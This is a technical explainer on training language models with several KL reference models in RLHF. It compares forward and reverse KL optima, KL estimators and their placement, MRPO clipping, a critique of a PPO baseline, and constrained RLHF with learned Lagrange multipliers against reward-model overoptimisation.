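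### Forward KL and the arithmetic mean

Aminian and colleagues also solve the problem with forward KL. In that case, the policy enters each term only through the average of log π(y) over a reference's samples. Averaging these terms over the references is the same as sampling from a mixture of them, so

Σ_k α_k KL(π_k‖π) = KL(π_A‖π) + D, with π_A(y) = Σ_k α_k π_k(y).

The constant D is the entropy of the mixture minus the weighted average of the references' entropies, where entropy is the average of −log probability. D does not depend on the policy, so once again a single reference is enough. The optimal policy is the single-reference one with π_A as the reference:

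π_opt(y) = β π_A(y)/(c − r(y)).

This solution is implicit because there is no general formula for the normalising constant c. If a developer can list the responses, c is easy to find by trial, because it lies between the highest reward and that reward plus β, and the total probability falls as c rises. For the table's last row, c is 1.447.

Sampling from π_A is also simple. A developer picks a reference at random according to the weights and has it generate the whole response. No comparable method exists for π_G.

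Forward-KL budgets are also easier to satisfy than reverse-KL budgets. The mixture gives every response at least α_k times its probability under π_k, so its forward KL from that reference is at most −log α_k. With two equally weighted references, this bound is 0.69 nats, however long the responses are and however much the references disagree. The smallest reverse-KL budget that a policy can meet for all references can be arbitrarily large.

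### Consensus or coverage

The choice between reverse and forward KL affects which responses the optimal policy can produce. Aminian and colleagues observe that the geometric mean covers only responses that every reference could produce, while the arithmetic mean covers any response that at least one could. If the references in the example were (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), the geometric mean would put all its probability on B, while the arithmetic mean would give 35% to A, 30% to B and 35% to C.

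Under reverse KL, the optimal policy therefore never produces a response that any positively weighted reference gives zero probability, whatever the reward. In practice, this exclusion is usually not absolute because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, language models rarely give a token zero probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

The strength of a soft veto depends on the reference's weight. Suppose π_1 finds two responses equally likely and π_2 finds one of them a million times less likely than the other. For the optimal policy to make both equally likely, the response that π_2 disfavors needs a reward advantage of about 14β with π_2 alone, 6.9β with equal weights, and 1.4β if π_2 has a weight of 0.1.

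A veto is useful when one of the references is a model trained to avoid dangerous instructions, because its low probabilities carry over to the combined reference. It is less useful when the references represent groups of people. A response that is normal for one group may be very unlikely under the other groups' models, and reverse KL penalises it even if the first group prefers it. A weak reference can also suppress a good answer by giving it a low probability.

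With forward KL, each group's typical responses keep some probability, including those the other groups would reject. This preserves variety in the responses, but unless the prompt indicates which group a user belongs to, the policy may give that user a response typical of another group.

Forward KL also guarantees less variety than "coverage" suggests. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies why models settle on one strategy for solving problems, proves that with forward KL, if the best strategy's reward is at least Δ higher than any other's, all the others together have a probability of at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the best strategy's probability under the reference. The same calculation works for responses. In the three-response example with β = 0.1 and one extra unit of reward for B, the limit is 8%, and A and C together have a probability of 7.8%. Each was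 the most likely response under one of the references, with a probability of 70%. Reverse KL leaves them with 0.012%, so forward KL preserves far more of their probability, but a strong reward still makes both rare.

These formulas describe exact optima, and a trained network may behave differently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates a case where fitting a new target with forward KL pulls probability away from an old cluster of likely responses, while reverse KL leaves that cluster in place. This runs against the usual view of forward KL as mass-covering. The result also depends on the model's starting point and the shapes of distribution it can represent.

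Variety is not always an advantage either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL in mathematical reasoning experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than was useful. Mathematics problems usually have one correct answer, but the extra randomness may be worth keeping where people legitimately want different answers.

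### How much preference data the solution requires

The exact formula uses the true reward, which developers have to estimate from comparisons. Aminian and colleagues calculate how the loss from estimation error shrinks as the number of comparisons, n, grows. In their analysis, a developer samples pairs of responses from the combined reference, records which response people prefer, fits a reward to these preferences, and uses the policy that is exactly optimal for the fitted reward.

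They measure the loss in two ways.

| Measure of loss | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Objective including the KL penalty | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Expected reward alone | 1/√n | 1/√n |

A developer needs about 10 times as many comparisons to cut the loss to a tenth if the loss shrinks as 1/n, and about 100 times as many if it shrinks as 1/√n. For forward KL, the rate for expected reward also requires β to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

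The faster rate matches the best result for a single reference. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that earlier analyses required on the order of 1/ε² samples for an error of ε, the same as without a KL penalty. Their analysis reduces this to the order of 1/ε when ε is small enough, which is equivalent to a rate of 1/n. Adding references therefore does not worsen the rate, though it can change the constants.

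Those constants are large. For reverse KL, the bound on the loss in the penalised objective is

(C/β) × 128 e^(4R) R² × log(M/δ)/n,

where R is the largest possible reward, M is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and C measures coverage. With R = 1, β = 0.1 and C = 1, bringing the bound down to 0.01 takes about seven million comparisons, multiplied by the logarithmic factor. With R = 5, the term 128 e^(4R) R² alone exceeds 1.5 trillion. The results are informative about how the error scales but do not tell a developer how many labels to buy.

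The bound also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. It requires bounded rewards, which Aminian and colleagues list as their main limitation. The coverage assumption requires that policies within a certain KL of the combined reference π_G never give a response more than C times its probability under π_G. If a good response is extremely rare under π_G, the comparisons will seldom include it and C will be large. This can happen when one reference gives the response a very low probability, even if the others produce it often. The analysis also assumes that the comparisons are between samples from π_G, but developers often use public datasets with responses from other models.

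### What the formula leaves uncomputed

The optimal policy is hard to compute even with the formula, because Z and F are sums over every possible response, as Z was with a single reference. For two equally weighted references, a developer can estimate F by sampling from π_1 and averaging √(π_2(y)/π_1(y)), but the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly as 1/F². If −log F is 31.6 nats, the estimate needs on the order of 10^27 samples.

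Sampling from π_G is hard for a related reason. The probability of each token depends on all the ways the response might continue. A shortcut is to sample each token from the normalised geometric mean of the references' next-token probabilities, but this produces a different distribution. Suppose both references give X and Y equal probability as the first token, agree completely after X, and disagree as in the table after Y. The shortcut chooses X half the time. Under π_G, the probability of X is 58%, because the later disagreement reduces the total weight of responses that begin with Y.

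Training avoids these sums. The penalty on a sampled response is

β[log π(y) − Σ_k α_k log π_k(y)],

which PPO can spread across tokens as it does with one reference. Log F is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient.

With only one reference, a policy that starts training as a copy of it has a KL of zero. With several references, as Le and colleagues note, the policy can start as a copy of only one of them. In the three-response example, a policy that starts as π_1 has an average KL of 0.58 nats, while the lowest possible average is 0.316 nats. Training would therefore move the policy from π_1 towards π_G even if every response earned the same reward.

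Developers can also use the formula in supervised training. He and colleagues sample responses from the current policy π_t and train the next policy to imitate them, giving each response the weight

(π_0(y)/π_t(y))^α exp(A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the response's advantage, its reward minus the average for that prompt. The weights favour responses with high rewards and those more likely under the starting model than under the current one. Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so the method can leave it out. The policy still has to generate and score new responses in each round.

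A missing formula therefore cannot explain why reinforcement learning would be slower or less stable with several references than with one. The formula exists, and PPO does not use it in either case. Rewriting the objective suggests a more likely source of trouble. The multi-reference problem is identical to ordinary RLHF with π_1 as the only reference and an adjusted reward:

r(y) + β Σ_k α_k log[π_k(y)/π_1(y)].

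Disagreement between the references can make the adjustment large enough to outweigh a strong human preference. If π_1 gives a response a log-probability of −50 and π_2 gives it −150, then with equal weights and β = 0.1 the adjustment is −5. A Bradley-Terry reward gap of just 2.94 means that 95% of labellers prefer one response to the other.

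## What happens when RL optimises several KL terms directly

The exact formula does not guarantee smooth training. Le and colleagues described direct reinforcement learning (RL) with several KL constraints as slow and unstable, like RLHF in general. Their evidence is an earlier paper on control tasks, with the same lead author, and their own test of PPO on the two-reference objective. The earlier paper, however, reports mostly good results.

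### Two KL terms in control tasks

Le, George and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play video games. Algorithms such as PPO hold each new policy close to the previous one, so a poor policy can keep pulling its successors back. The paper's method, Memory-Constrained Policy Optimization (MCPO), adds a second anchor, a "virtual" policy whose parameters are a weighted average of up to 40 past policies. A small neural network chooses the weights. The new policy π maximises

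E[A] − β[(1 − α) KL(π_old‖π) + α KL(π_virtual‖π)],

where A is the estimated advantage of the chosen action. The weight α shifts towards whichever anchor has the higher estimated return. The coefficient β switches between 0.01 and 10, taking the larger value when the new policy has moved further from the old one than the virtual policy has.

MCPO had the best average score on all three classical control tasks. On six harder tasks with simulated robots, it came first on two and second on the other four. Across nine Atari games, its average score relative to human players was 230, compared with 196 for the next best method. Its scores did not vary unusually between runs. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the standard deviation over five runs was 595 points, compared with about 1,600 for PPO. On HumanoidStandup, however, it was 32,801, compared with 6,663 for PPO.

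The second KL term also seems to have contributed to these results. On a difficult walking task, removing the term, fixing α at 0.5 or using only the virtual policy each lowered the return by 50 or 100 points. The choice of anchor mattered even more, as the score on Humanoid fell from 4,848 to 353 when the team replaced the learned weights with a plain average of past policies.

MCPO therefore does not support the claim that several KL terms are inherently unstable, but it is a much easier case than keeping a language model close to several others. Both of its anchors come from the training run itself and move with the policy. Its KL terms compare probabilities for a single action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so software can compute them exactly. For whole responses from a language model, developers have to estimate KL from samples.

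### Three estimators of KL

Suppose the policy has produced a response y, and let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Developers commonly use one of three estimators:

- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of k1 over the policy's samples is, by definition, the reverse KL. A single value of k1 can be negative, even though the KL never is. The estimator k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero, so k3 has the same average as k1, but k3 is never negative. The estimator k2 is also never negative, but its average generally differs from the reverse KL.

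The table shows each estimator's average on the two-response example from the first section, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Estimator | Policy 50/50, reference 99/1 | Policy 99/1, reference 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| k1 | 1.61 (2.30) | 0.64 (0.46) |
| k2 | 3.94 (3.71) | 0.31 (0.74) |
| k3 | 1.61 (1.32) | 0.64 (4.47) |

Shah and colleagues note that many developers prefer k3 because it has lower variance. Its variance is lower when the policy and the reference are similar, and in the middle column. In the right-hand column, k3 is ten times as noisy as k1, because the policy occasionally samples a response that is 50 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, which makes ρ large. A policy cannot be close to several references that are far apart, so k3 may lose its advantage in multi-reference training.

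### In the reward or in the loss

Training needs both the value of the KL and its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. A parameter update affects the average KL by changing both the estimate for each sampled response and how often the policy produces that response.

Adding the KL estimate to the loss captures only the change in the estimate for each sampled response, because automatic differentiation cannot work backwards through sampling. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in how often the model produces each response, because the algorithm treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes heavily penalised responses less likely.

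The gradient of k1 for a response is the gradient of log π(y), which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting k1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it to the loss only adds noise, with no pull towards the reference. With k3, neither placement alone gives the correct gradient.

Shah and colleagues tested all four ways of placing k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

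| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No pull towards the reference | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen's was unstable at β = 1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every β.

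Both stable combinations produced usable models, but k1 in the reward produced better ones than k3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Using an estimator in both the reward and the loss also restores the correct gradient, and these combinations did better than k3 in the loss alone in a further test with Qwen.

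In asynchronous training, where responses come from an older version of the policy, runs without a KL penalty became unstable. Using the k1 estimator in the reward and using the k3 estimator in the loss both kept training stable.

These experiments used one reference model and problems with checkable answers, so they do not measure the effect of extra references. They do show that an RL run can collapse because of which KL estimator is used and where it is put, details that many papers omit. Le and colleagues do not report either for their PPO test.

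### What happens to the estimators with several references

With k1 in the reward, the weighted penalties for each sampled response add up to the single penalty derived earlier, log π(y) − Σ_k α_k log π_k(y). The standard deviation of this combined penalty is at most the largest of the separate penalties' standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a weighted sum never exceeds the weighted sum of the standard deviations, and the weights sum to one. It can be much smaller. For example, with the references (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) from the previous section and a policy that gives all three responses equal probability, the k1 penalty for either reference alone has a standard deviation of 0.81 nats. With equal weights, the combined penalty has a standard deviation of 0.13 nats, because responses with a high penalty under one reference often have a low penalty under the other.

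This guarantee depends on the weights summing to one. A developer who gives each of ten references its own penalty with β = 0.1 has in effect set β = 1, so both the penalty and its noise can be ten times as large.

With k1 in the loss instead, the references do not affect the gradient, however many there are, because log π_k(y) does not depend on the policy's parameters.

With k3 in the loss, the references do affect training. Shah and colleagues show that this combination acts like a forward KL penalty on each next token, given the text the policy has already written. A weighted sum of forward KL terms pulls the policy towards the arithmetic mean of the references, whereas the multi-reference objective is based on their geometric mean. A developer can easily train towards the arithmetic mean by accident, because k3 in the loss is the usual choice in group relative policy optimization (GRPO),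 a popular algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.

The difference matters most when one reference model is meant to prevent certain outputs. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, one of which is dangerous. A general-purpose model gives the dangerous token a probability of 50%, and a safety-trained model gives it 0.01%. With equal weights, the normalised geometric mean gives it about 1%, while the arithmetic mean gives it 25%.

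### Why references disagree

The limit on noise helps little if one of the terms is extremely noisy. With two references, a policy that starts as a copy of π_1 already has a k1 penalty of βα_2 log[π_1(y)/π_2(y)] in the first batch, and its size depends on how much the references differ.

Le and colleagues report that models from different families can differ by hundreds of nats in the log-probability they assign to the same text. They attribute this to differences in architecture, training data and tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. One tokeniser may treat a word as a single token while another splits it into three, so the two models predict different sequences. Small differences per token also add up. If one model's log-probability for a response is 0.5 nats per token lower than another's, the gap over 300 tokens is 150 nats.

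Only the part of this gap that varies between responses to the same prompt affects training. If π_2 gives every response a log-probability 100 nats lower than π_1 does, the difference cancels, because PPO compares each response with an expected outcome. Suppose instead that the gap varies between responses with a standard deviation of 50 nats. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the penalty then has a standard deviation of 2.5 units of reward. If the reward itself has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the penalty, the reward accounts for only 14% of the variance in the total that PPO tries to increase.

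Response length is one source of such variation. With the same settings and a gap of 0.5 nats per token, a response that is 100 tokens longer loses an extra 2.5 units of reward. The policy could learn to write short answers simply because its second reference matches its style poorly.

Different tokenisers also cause a problem. PPO implementations usually spread the KL penalty across the tokens of a response, but one model's tokens may not line up with another's. A developer can apply the second reference's penalty at the end of the response instead, which gives PPO less information about which tokens to change. References that share an origin, like the teachers in some multi-teacher distillation, largely avoid the mismatch.

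Disagreement among the references affects DPO-style losses less than it affects PPO. In DPO-style losses, the references' scores affect the update for a preference pair only through a factor between 0 and 1, so a large disagreement can distort the update but cannot make it arbitrarily large. PPO's penalty has no such limit. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which keeps the updates to a reasonable size, but the penalty can still outweigh the reward.

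### Clipping and adaptive weights

Le and colleagues' own method, multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), is a DPO-style loss that uses the harmonic-mean surrogate as its reference. To limit disagreement, they clip the score of every other reference so that it stays near that of π_1, the model from which the policy starts:

(1 + ε) log π_1(y) ≤ log π_k(y) ≤ (1 − ε) log π_1(y).

If π_1 gives a response a log-probability of −50 and ε = 0.05, the permitted range is −52.5 to −47.5. A second reference that gives the response −150 is treated as giving −52.5, which reduces the gap from 100 nats to 2.5. This removes most of the disagreement but also loses information, since a second reference that gave −60 would be treated as −52.5 too.

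The value of ε varies between responses. For each preference pair, the method divides a total of ε_max between the two responses in proportion to the absolute sum of their log-probabilities under all the references. If these sums are −200 for the preferred response and −300 for the rejected one, ε_max = 0.1 gives ε = 0.04 and ε = 0.06. The reasoning is that a high log-probability suggests the references are reliable on that text, so the policy should stay closer to π_1. But log-probabilities also fall with length, so a longer response usually gets a larger ε whether or not the references are reliable on it. In the team's tests, a fixed ε of 0.1 did better than ordinary DPO, and the adaptive version did better still.

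MRPO also chooses the reference weights separately for each pair:

α_k ∝ |log π_k(y_w) − log π_k(y_l)|.

If one reference separates the two responses by 5 nats and another by 15, they get weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The adaptive weights matched or beat the best fixed weights in the team's tests. But a confident reference gets more weight even when it prefers the wrong response, because the rule uses the absolute value of the separation. Wu and Echarghaoui found that Phi-3-Medium, the most overconfident and inaccurate of their seven references, dominated when they based the weights on confidence. They also object that MRPO calculates the weights from the same pair it then trains on, which encourages overfitting.

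Neither mechanism transfers directly to PPO, because the formulas for ε and α_k compare the two responses in a preference pair, whereas PPO scores each response the policy generates. A developer could still clip with a fixed ε.

Le and colleagues tested clipping on a small mathematics dataset with 2,178 training pairs and 242 test pairs. In one setting, both references were versions of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and in the other they were Llama and Mistral. The table shows the share of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

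| ε_max | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| No clipping | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Every setting with ε_max above zero used two references, but only the pair from different families became unstable. For that pair, the loss reached 10 and occasionally infinity when ε_max was 1 or more. A DPO loss is 0.69 when the policy has no preference between two responses. A loss of 10 means the policy ranks them in the wrong order by about 10 units of implicit reward, or 100 nats at β = 0.1, which fits the scale of disagreement the team describes.

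This is the best evidence that disagreement causes more trouble than the number of references, but it comes from supervised training, so it only suggests what would happen with PPO. The test set is also small, which gives a single run's accuracy a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The fall from 0.61 to 0.45 is therefore convincing, but the difference between 0.54 and 0.56 could be noise.

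The pair from different families also produced the largest gain with clipping. Le and colleagues conclude that diverse references are more useful as long as clipping limits their effect. A second model very similar to the first is easy to train with but adds little.

### The test of PPO

The May 2024 version of the MRPO paper did not test RL. The version published in April 2025 added a PPO baseline, which fits a reward model and then optimises the two-reference objective directly with PPO. It also added a distillation baseline, which combines the DPO loss for π_1 with a KL penalty towards π_2, estimated from the policy's own samples. A third baseline, Multi-DPO, is a weighted sum of separate DPO losses.

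The reference models were Llama-2-7b-chat and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. The three datasets covered general questions (S1, with 364 training pairs), AI and machine learning (S2, with 502) and mathematics (S3, the dataset from the clipping test). The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over five runs, of the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. "Llama" and "Mistral" indicate which model the policy started from.

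| Dataset and starting model | DPO, one reference | PPO | Distillation | Multi-DPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, Llama | 93.9 ± 1.4 | 67.6 ± 3.6 | 78.4 ± 7.3 | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 97.2 ± 1.7 |
| S1, Mistral | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 86.8 ± 2.8 | 98.0 ± 0.8 | 99.5 ± 0.8 |
| S2, Llama | 94.4 ± 2.9 | 83.3 ± 2.0 | 94.3 ± 2.4 | 95.5 ± 1.2 | 97.0 ± 3.2 |
| S2, Mistral | 96.7 ± 1.8 | 88.8 ± 0.7 | 96.3 ± 2.4 | 96.3 ± 1.2 | 97.0 ± 1.6 |
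| S3, Llama | 54.8 ± 5.4 | 50.6 ± 1.2 | 46.9 ± 7.0 | 41.1 ± 3.6 | 61.3 ± 5.2 |
| S3, Mistral | 52.2 ± 3.7 | 49.9 ± 5.5 | 51.8 ± 3.8 | 50.8 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 1.9 |

PPO came last on S1 and S2 by a wide margin, and on S3 it did no better than guessing. In some runs it failed to improve on the model it started from. Le and colleagues suggest that RL is unstable, especially with several reference models.

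The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because it does not include PPO with a single reference. If single-reference PPO had also scored about 68% on S1, the second KL term would not be the cause. The distillation results hint that the second KL term may be at least partly responsible, since adding a KL penalty towards Mistral to the DPO loss lowered accuracy on S1 from 93.9% to 78.4% without PPO. But the same penalty made almost no difference on S2.

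PPO also seems to have trained without clipping, since the team lists the other multi-reference methods (MRPO, Multi-DPO and distillation) as using it, but not PPO. Without clipping, MRPO fell to 45% on S3 when the references were Llama and Mistral, below PPO's 50.6% for the same pair. Multi-DPO did not converge without clipping. Much of PPO's disadvantage could therefore come from being exposed, without clipping, to the full disagreement between the references.

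The amount of training was small for RL. The baselines all used a batch size of 8 and made three passes through the data. If PPO generated one response per prompt on each pass, it trained on about 1,100 responses on S1, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used batches of at least 512 and trained on two million responses. A batch of 8 is also very noisy. If the penalty has a standard deviation of 2.5 units of reward, its average over 8 responses has a standard error of about 0.9. The reward model was trained on only 364 comparisons.

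The team had only one GPU and trained 7-billion-parameter models with 4-bit LoRA, which stores the original model at low precision and trains only a small set of added parameters. These limits applied to all the methods in the table but may have affected PPO more. The team also chose PPO's reference weight from only three values, using S1 alone.

The measure of success also favours DPO-style methods. A model ranks a pair correctly if its implicit reward, β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is higher for the preferred response. DPO trains directly on this comparison. PPO learns from responses the policy generates, and can improve them without changing how the policy ranks two responses from a dataset.

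With two references, the measure can even mark a perfect policy as wrong. For every method except MRPO, the team calculated the implicit reward from a single reference. But the exact optimum of the two-reference objective satisfies

β log[π_opt(y)/π_1(y)] = r(y) + βα_2 log[π_2(y)/π_1(y)] + constant.

The middle term on the right measures disagreement between the references, which is unrelated to what people prefer. As in the earlier example, a disagreement of 100 nats over one of the two responses can reverse a preference shared by 95% of labellers. A fairer measure would use the combined reference π_G or judges' comparisons of generated responses. Le and colleagues made such comparisons between MRPO and DPO, using GPT-4o as the judge on 300 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. MRPO won 45% of the comparisons and lost 31%. The test did not include PPO.

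The spread of the results does not look much like instability either. PPO's standard deviation averages 2.4 points over the six rows, slightly less than DPO's 2.7, while distillation's is 4.3. PPO's scores were consistently low, as one would expect from too little training or an unsuitable measure. This does not rule out instability, because runs can be unstable during training and still end at similar scores.

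The test therefore shows that a small PPO run, apparently without clipping, did badly on a measure suited to DPO. This result is a good reason to try MRPO first when data and hardware are limited, but weak evidence that using several KL terms makes RL unstable.

### Later tests

No one appears to have published a replication of the PPO comparison. Wu and Echarghaoui's study is the closest follow-up, but it tested MRPO and Multi-DPO, not RL. Its reference models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and its policy had 0.5 billion.

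On UltraFeedback, which has fairly long responses, both methods with Le's adaptive weights failed within five batches because the gradients became undefined. Lowering the learning rate and limiting gradient size did not help. The same methods trained normally on SafeRLHF, which has shorter responses, and Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that length made the calculation unstable. MRPO's combined reference score is close to the lowest of the seven references' scores, and the loss depends on the difference between two such minimums, which small changes can destabilise.

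That explanation is incomplete, because the references' scores can affect the gradient only through a factor between 0 and 1. An undefined gradient must have another immediate cause, such as an overflow in low-precision arithmetic. The failure still matters to anyone who wants to use the method, but it does not prove that multi-reference objectives are inherently unstable.

When training worked, it was more erratic with several references. In a representative run on SafeRLHF, accuracy fell at one or two of the ten points measured with single-reference DPO, and at four or five with the other methods. The researchers suggest that the KL terms pull the policy in conflicting directions. In methods that switched to a different reference for each batch, the direction of the pull also kept changing.

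The two studies also disagree about whether extra references help. On three larger datasets, Le and colleagues found that MRPO beat DPO by 3 to 5 percentage points when the policy started as Llama and the second reference was Mistral, the stronger model on these tasks. When the policy started as Mistral, the gain was about 1 point or less. With three references, MRPO's average scores on general benchmarks were 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than DPO's. In Wu and Echarghaoui's tests, single-reference DPO usually performed best, and Multi-DPO did at least as well as MRPO.

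Their policy was much smaller, and they trained it for one pass through 5,000 pairs without fully tuning β or the learning rate. Most of their references also had similar accuracy on the test data, so there was less to gain from combining them. Le's largest gains came from adding a stronger model to a weaker one, so the difference in results may depend on the references as much as on the method.

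## Constrained RLHF with learned weights

In constrained RLHF, a developer sets limits instead of weights, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights until the policy meets the limits. Researchers have tested this mainly with several rewards and one reference model, but the same method works for limits on KL.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

Researchers in RL usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action changes the state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the rule is simply to append that token. A constrained Markov decision process adds further rewards, each with a threshold that its average must reach. If r_0 is the main reward, the problem is

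max_π E[r_0], subject to E[r_j] ≥ b_j for j = 1, …, N.

Formulation (b) has this form if r_0 includes the KL penalty. The Lagrangian combines the main reward and the constraints in one expression,

L(π, λ) = E[r_0] + Σ_j λ_j (E[r_j] − b_j),

and constrained RLHF looks for the policy that solves max_π min_{λ≥0} L(π, λ).

The minimisation over λ enforces the constraints. If a policy falls short of a threshold, the term in brackets is negative and a larger λ_j lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the minimum is at λ_j = 0 and the constraint has no effect. The gradient of L with respect to λ_j is the term in brackets, which leads to a simple update:

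λ_j ← max(0, λ_j + η(b_j − E[r_j])),

where η is a step size. For an upper limit, such as a maximum cost, the difference changes sign.

The multiplier at the solution also measures how quickly the main reward falls as the constraint's threshold rises. If λ_j is 2, raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the main reward by about 0.02.

### One training step

A step of constrained PPO adds two operations to the ordinary PPO step.

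1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. Each reward model scores every response, and the batch averages estimate how far the policy is from each threshold.
3. The algorithm raises the multiplier of each constraint that the policy violates and lowers the others, stopping at zero.
4. The algorithm estimates a separate advantage for each reward and mixes them using the current multipliers: A = A_0 + Σ_j λ_j A_j.
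5. PPO updates the policy with the mixed advantage and its usual clipping.

Suppose a harmlessness score must average at least 0.5 but averages 0.3 in this batch. With a step size of η = 0.5, the multiplier λ rises from 1 to 1.1. For a response with an advantage of 1 on the main reward and −0.95 on harmlessness, the mixed advantage falls from 0.05 to −0.045, so PPO now makes the response less likely.

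Algorithms differ in the order of their steps and in how much they train the policy between multiplier updates. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, update the multipliers after the policy. Li and colleagues distinguish methods that take a few gradient steps between multiplier updates from methods that bring the policy close to its optimum each time.

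### The adaptive KL coefficient as a multiplier

Many developers already use a learned weight without calling it one. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to keep KL near a target computes the relative error

e = (KL − target)/target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and replaces β with β(1 + 0.1e). Moskovitz's team points out that β then behaves like a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that KL must not exceed the target, since KL minus the target is the gradient for such a multiplier.

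Ziegler's version changes β by a percentage, so β never reaches zero. The limit on e also makes β slow to change, since doubling it takes about 35 updates even if KL is ten times the target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a failure of adaptive control in a PPO run with an initial β of 0.05. The reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far from the reference that the KL penalty dominated the reward.

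The controller could handle several references if a developer gave each one its own target and coefficient β_k. This would be primal-dual training for formulation (d). If the budgets are incompatible, however, at least one coefficient will tend to keep growing until the penalties outweigh the reward.

### Proxy points in a small dialogue model

Moskovitz's team used constraints to address reward model overoptimisation, in which a policy's score on a reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. They call the score at which quality peaks the proxy point. They aimed to train the policy until each reward reached its proxy point and no further.

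The experiments used GPT-2 and DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed conversations that yielded 35,000 training examples. The model read a few turns of a conversation and wrote the next one. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the reply matches the words and phrasing of the real one. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier put both replies in the same category, such as "inform" or "question", and 0 otherwise.

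To find the proxy points, the team trained PPO on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. Quality rose and then fell for both rewards. Because the two rewards are correlated, the team also fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores. The surface peaked at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differed from the peaks for each reward alone.

They compared five methods.

| Method | Objective |
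|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with a target KL |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise a fixed weighted sum of squared distances from the proxy points |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL, with each reward equal to its proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximise the rewards, with each at or below its proxy point |

In the variants that minimise KL, the optimal policy for given multipliers is proportional to π_ref exp(Σ_j λ_j r_j). The multipliers determine both the balance between the rewards and the distance from the reference, so these variants do not need a separate β. In ξ-PPO, a multiplier can also be negative, which pushes a reward back down after it passes its target.

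Over five random seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. This gap may be partly because μ-PPO uses an inequality constraint, which allowed the intent score to continue past its proxy point. In training runs three times as long, with three seeds, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO. The weights chosen for PPO suited only the original training length.

All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but produced lower quality than the other constrained variants, which the team attributes to instability. The method's objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down. In one run, the multipliers and rewards swung widely because the policy and the multipliers kept reacting to each other. Averaging over seeds can hide such swings.

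Quality depended heavily on the thresholds. Setting them 10% too low made ξ-PPO improve faster at first but level off at a lower quality. Setting them 10% too high gave too little weight to the KL objective and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, which also lowered quality. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than thresholds from each reward separately.

Finding these thresholds took ten preliminary runs. For a fair comparison, the team also allowed ten runs to choose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT. Another variant, which measured quality repeatedly to search for the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length, also did well. The team cautions that only a small range of thresholds was achievable in this task, so the search may have started close to good thresholds.

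"Quality" here was an average of six automatic measures of word overlap and variety, with no human judges. The team chose these measures because they rise and then fall as the two rewards increase. The experiment is good evidence that multipliers can hold rewards near chosen levels and that the choice of level matters, but it provides little evidence about whether people would prefer the resulting dialogue.

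### Three practical fixes

The basic update did not work well enough on its own, so Moskovitz's team made three changes.

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Keep each weight between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for equality constraints | Noisy measurements and a changing objective can make the multipliers unstable |
| Use little or no momentum when updating the multipliers (they used 0.1) | Momentum keeps a weight high after the policy has met the constraint, or low after it has broken it |
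| Measure constraints from the rewards of sampled responses, not from the value network | The value network is inaccurate early in training and can make a broken constraint look satisfied |

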